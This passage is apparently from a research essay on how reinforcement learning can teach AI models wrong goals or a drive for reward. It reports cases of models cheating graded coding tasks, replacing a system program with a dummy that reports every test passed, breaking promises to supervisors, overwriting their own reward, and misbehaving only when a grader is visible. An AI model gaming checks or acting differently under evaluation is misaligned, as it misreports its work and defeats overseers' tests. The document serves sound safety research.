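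Changing the weight on the coin could not have prevented this. On every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so a policy that sought the coin and one that sought the end would have had the same expected return whether the weight was 10 or 10,000. Something other than the reward had to determine which policy the agent learned, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn. Moving right is useful at almost every step, while the coin matters only at the last one.

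Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But in a maze, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the training levels spread the cheese over quite a large area.

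In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. It had learned to treat keys as a goal, even though the reward function gave nothing for collecting them. This differs from cases where designers reward a means, which can produce an agent that neglects the end.

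An agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it, past the point where its estimates were highest, in all 114 cases where it got that far.

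### When the reward becomes the goal

The CoinRun agent had no concept of training or rewards. A system that has these concepts could pursue the reward itself, and critics of Turner's essay think training would favour this. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A model that always does the task properly passes 95 per cent of the tasks. A model that writes whatever it predicts the tests will accept could pass them all, so training pushes towards the second policy. The two would score equally if all the tests were correct, but few large collections of tasks are free of faulty tests.

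Turner has since accepted part of this. In 2022, Turner assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it had any idea of reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that puts its reward signal first.

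The possibilities are hard to tell apart by watching training. In a version of the battle game where only winning earns reward, and destroying the enemy base always wins, three capable agents might behave like this:

| What the agent pursues | In training | New map, where holding a flag wins | Told that draws now earn the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Wins | Goes for the flag | Plays to win |
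| Destroying the base | Wins | Attacks the base | Attacks the base |
| Reward | Wins | Goes for the flag | Plays for a draw |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the last column experimentally. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models tested were an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training.

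| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time. Its honesty under the other belief therefore depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. During training, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers on coding style, where nothing moral was at stake. Its responses to other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

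This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what earns reward. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because the measure would give the same result for a model that sought approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

Tampering with the reward seems to be much rarer. In a 2024 study, Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that progressed from easily found forms of gaming, such as flattery, to more sophisticated ones. Some models then overwrote their own reward, but in well under 1 per cent of trials. Turner counts that low rate as support for his view. Anthropic stressed that the tampering happened at all, and that training the models to be harmless did not make it rarer.

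In a sense, a reward-seeking model follows the trade-offs in its reward function. But it uses the weights as information about what the grader rewards, so it would follow different weights as soon as it inferred that the grader had changed.

### How far rewarded cheating spreads

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported on Hacker Opus, a version of Claude Opus they trained on the worst environments they could find. Many of these environments contain malformed or impossible tasks, so a model earns reward mainly by cheating.

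The trained model cheated and hacked on graded tasks. On tests of its conduct unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its surroundings.

The priority that training had instilled thus depended on a condition, and a developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed it. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, along a direction that separates automatic from human grading. This changed how often the model cheated, stated falsehoods and chose violent actions, though they are unsure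 how to interpret the result.

Results from other experiments differ on how far learning to cheat leads to wider misbehaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found that models that learned to cheat on real coding environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced this with open models, but the wider misbehaviour appeared inconsistently.

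*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports almost no broader misalignment in models trained to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding tasks that rewarded cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that reported every test as passed. Yet both models scored about the same as before on tests of sabotage and deception. In unfamiliar environments they often tried one trick and gave up, even when they could have read the reward function in a file. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward.

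MacDiarmid's team first trained its models on documents about reward hacking, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered the tricks themselves. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), found that training on text that merely discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could, without any reward, raise or lower the amount of cheating. Nobody has yet shown that such documents explain the first two teams' conflicting results, and their studies also differed in models and tasks.

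The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different division in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), between reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward. Some rewarded behaviour becomes a reflex, such as a writing style that a model keeps using after the user has asked it to stop. Flexible pursuit of reward adapts to the situation and may appear mainly when a model seems to be under test. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in reply that if a model can't easily guess what a complicated grader rewards, the best way to score well may be to help the user. Critics pointed out that models also cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding work, so the boundary between tests and ordinary use is not a reliable safeguard.

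Developers can try to give a model good priorities before training it on a reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps it gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for a model without the constitution. After 120 steps the two rates were about the same.

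The same reward produced nearly the same behaviour in both models, but their reasoning differed. Of the harmful answers from the model with the constitution, 92 per cent included an argument that its rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was only a small weapon. The figure for the other model was 34 per cent.

### What the weights still decide

A designer can't read a trained system's priorities from its reward function, but the weights still rank behaviours for training. If cheating earns 1 and honest work earns 0.3 on average, training will tend to strengthen cheating once the system has tried it. This is true whether the system ends up pursuing reward, following a habit or making excuses for cheating. The designer can see that the ranking is wrong without knowing what the system has learned to pursue.

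A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that ranks outcomes correctly, and this needs a different remedy. The CARLA driving reward ranked crashing halfway along a route above staying parked, which training on more varied roads would not correct. Changing the weights would not have helped with the coin reward, because it already ranked everything correctly. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how the system scores on its reward. A system that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, while one that has learned the wrong goal from a good reward scores poorly once the situation changes.

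That comparison would not detect a system that pursues the reward itself, because such a system would score well on a good reward in both situations. Detecting it requires a test like the one by Højmark and colleagues, which changes what the system believes about its grader but keeps the task the same.
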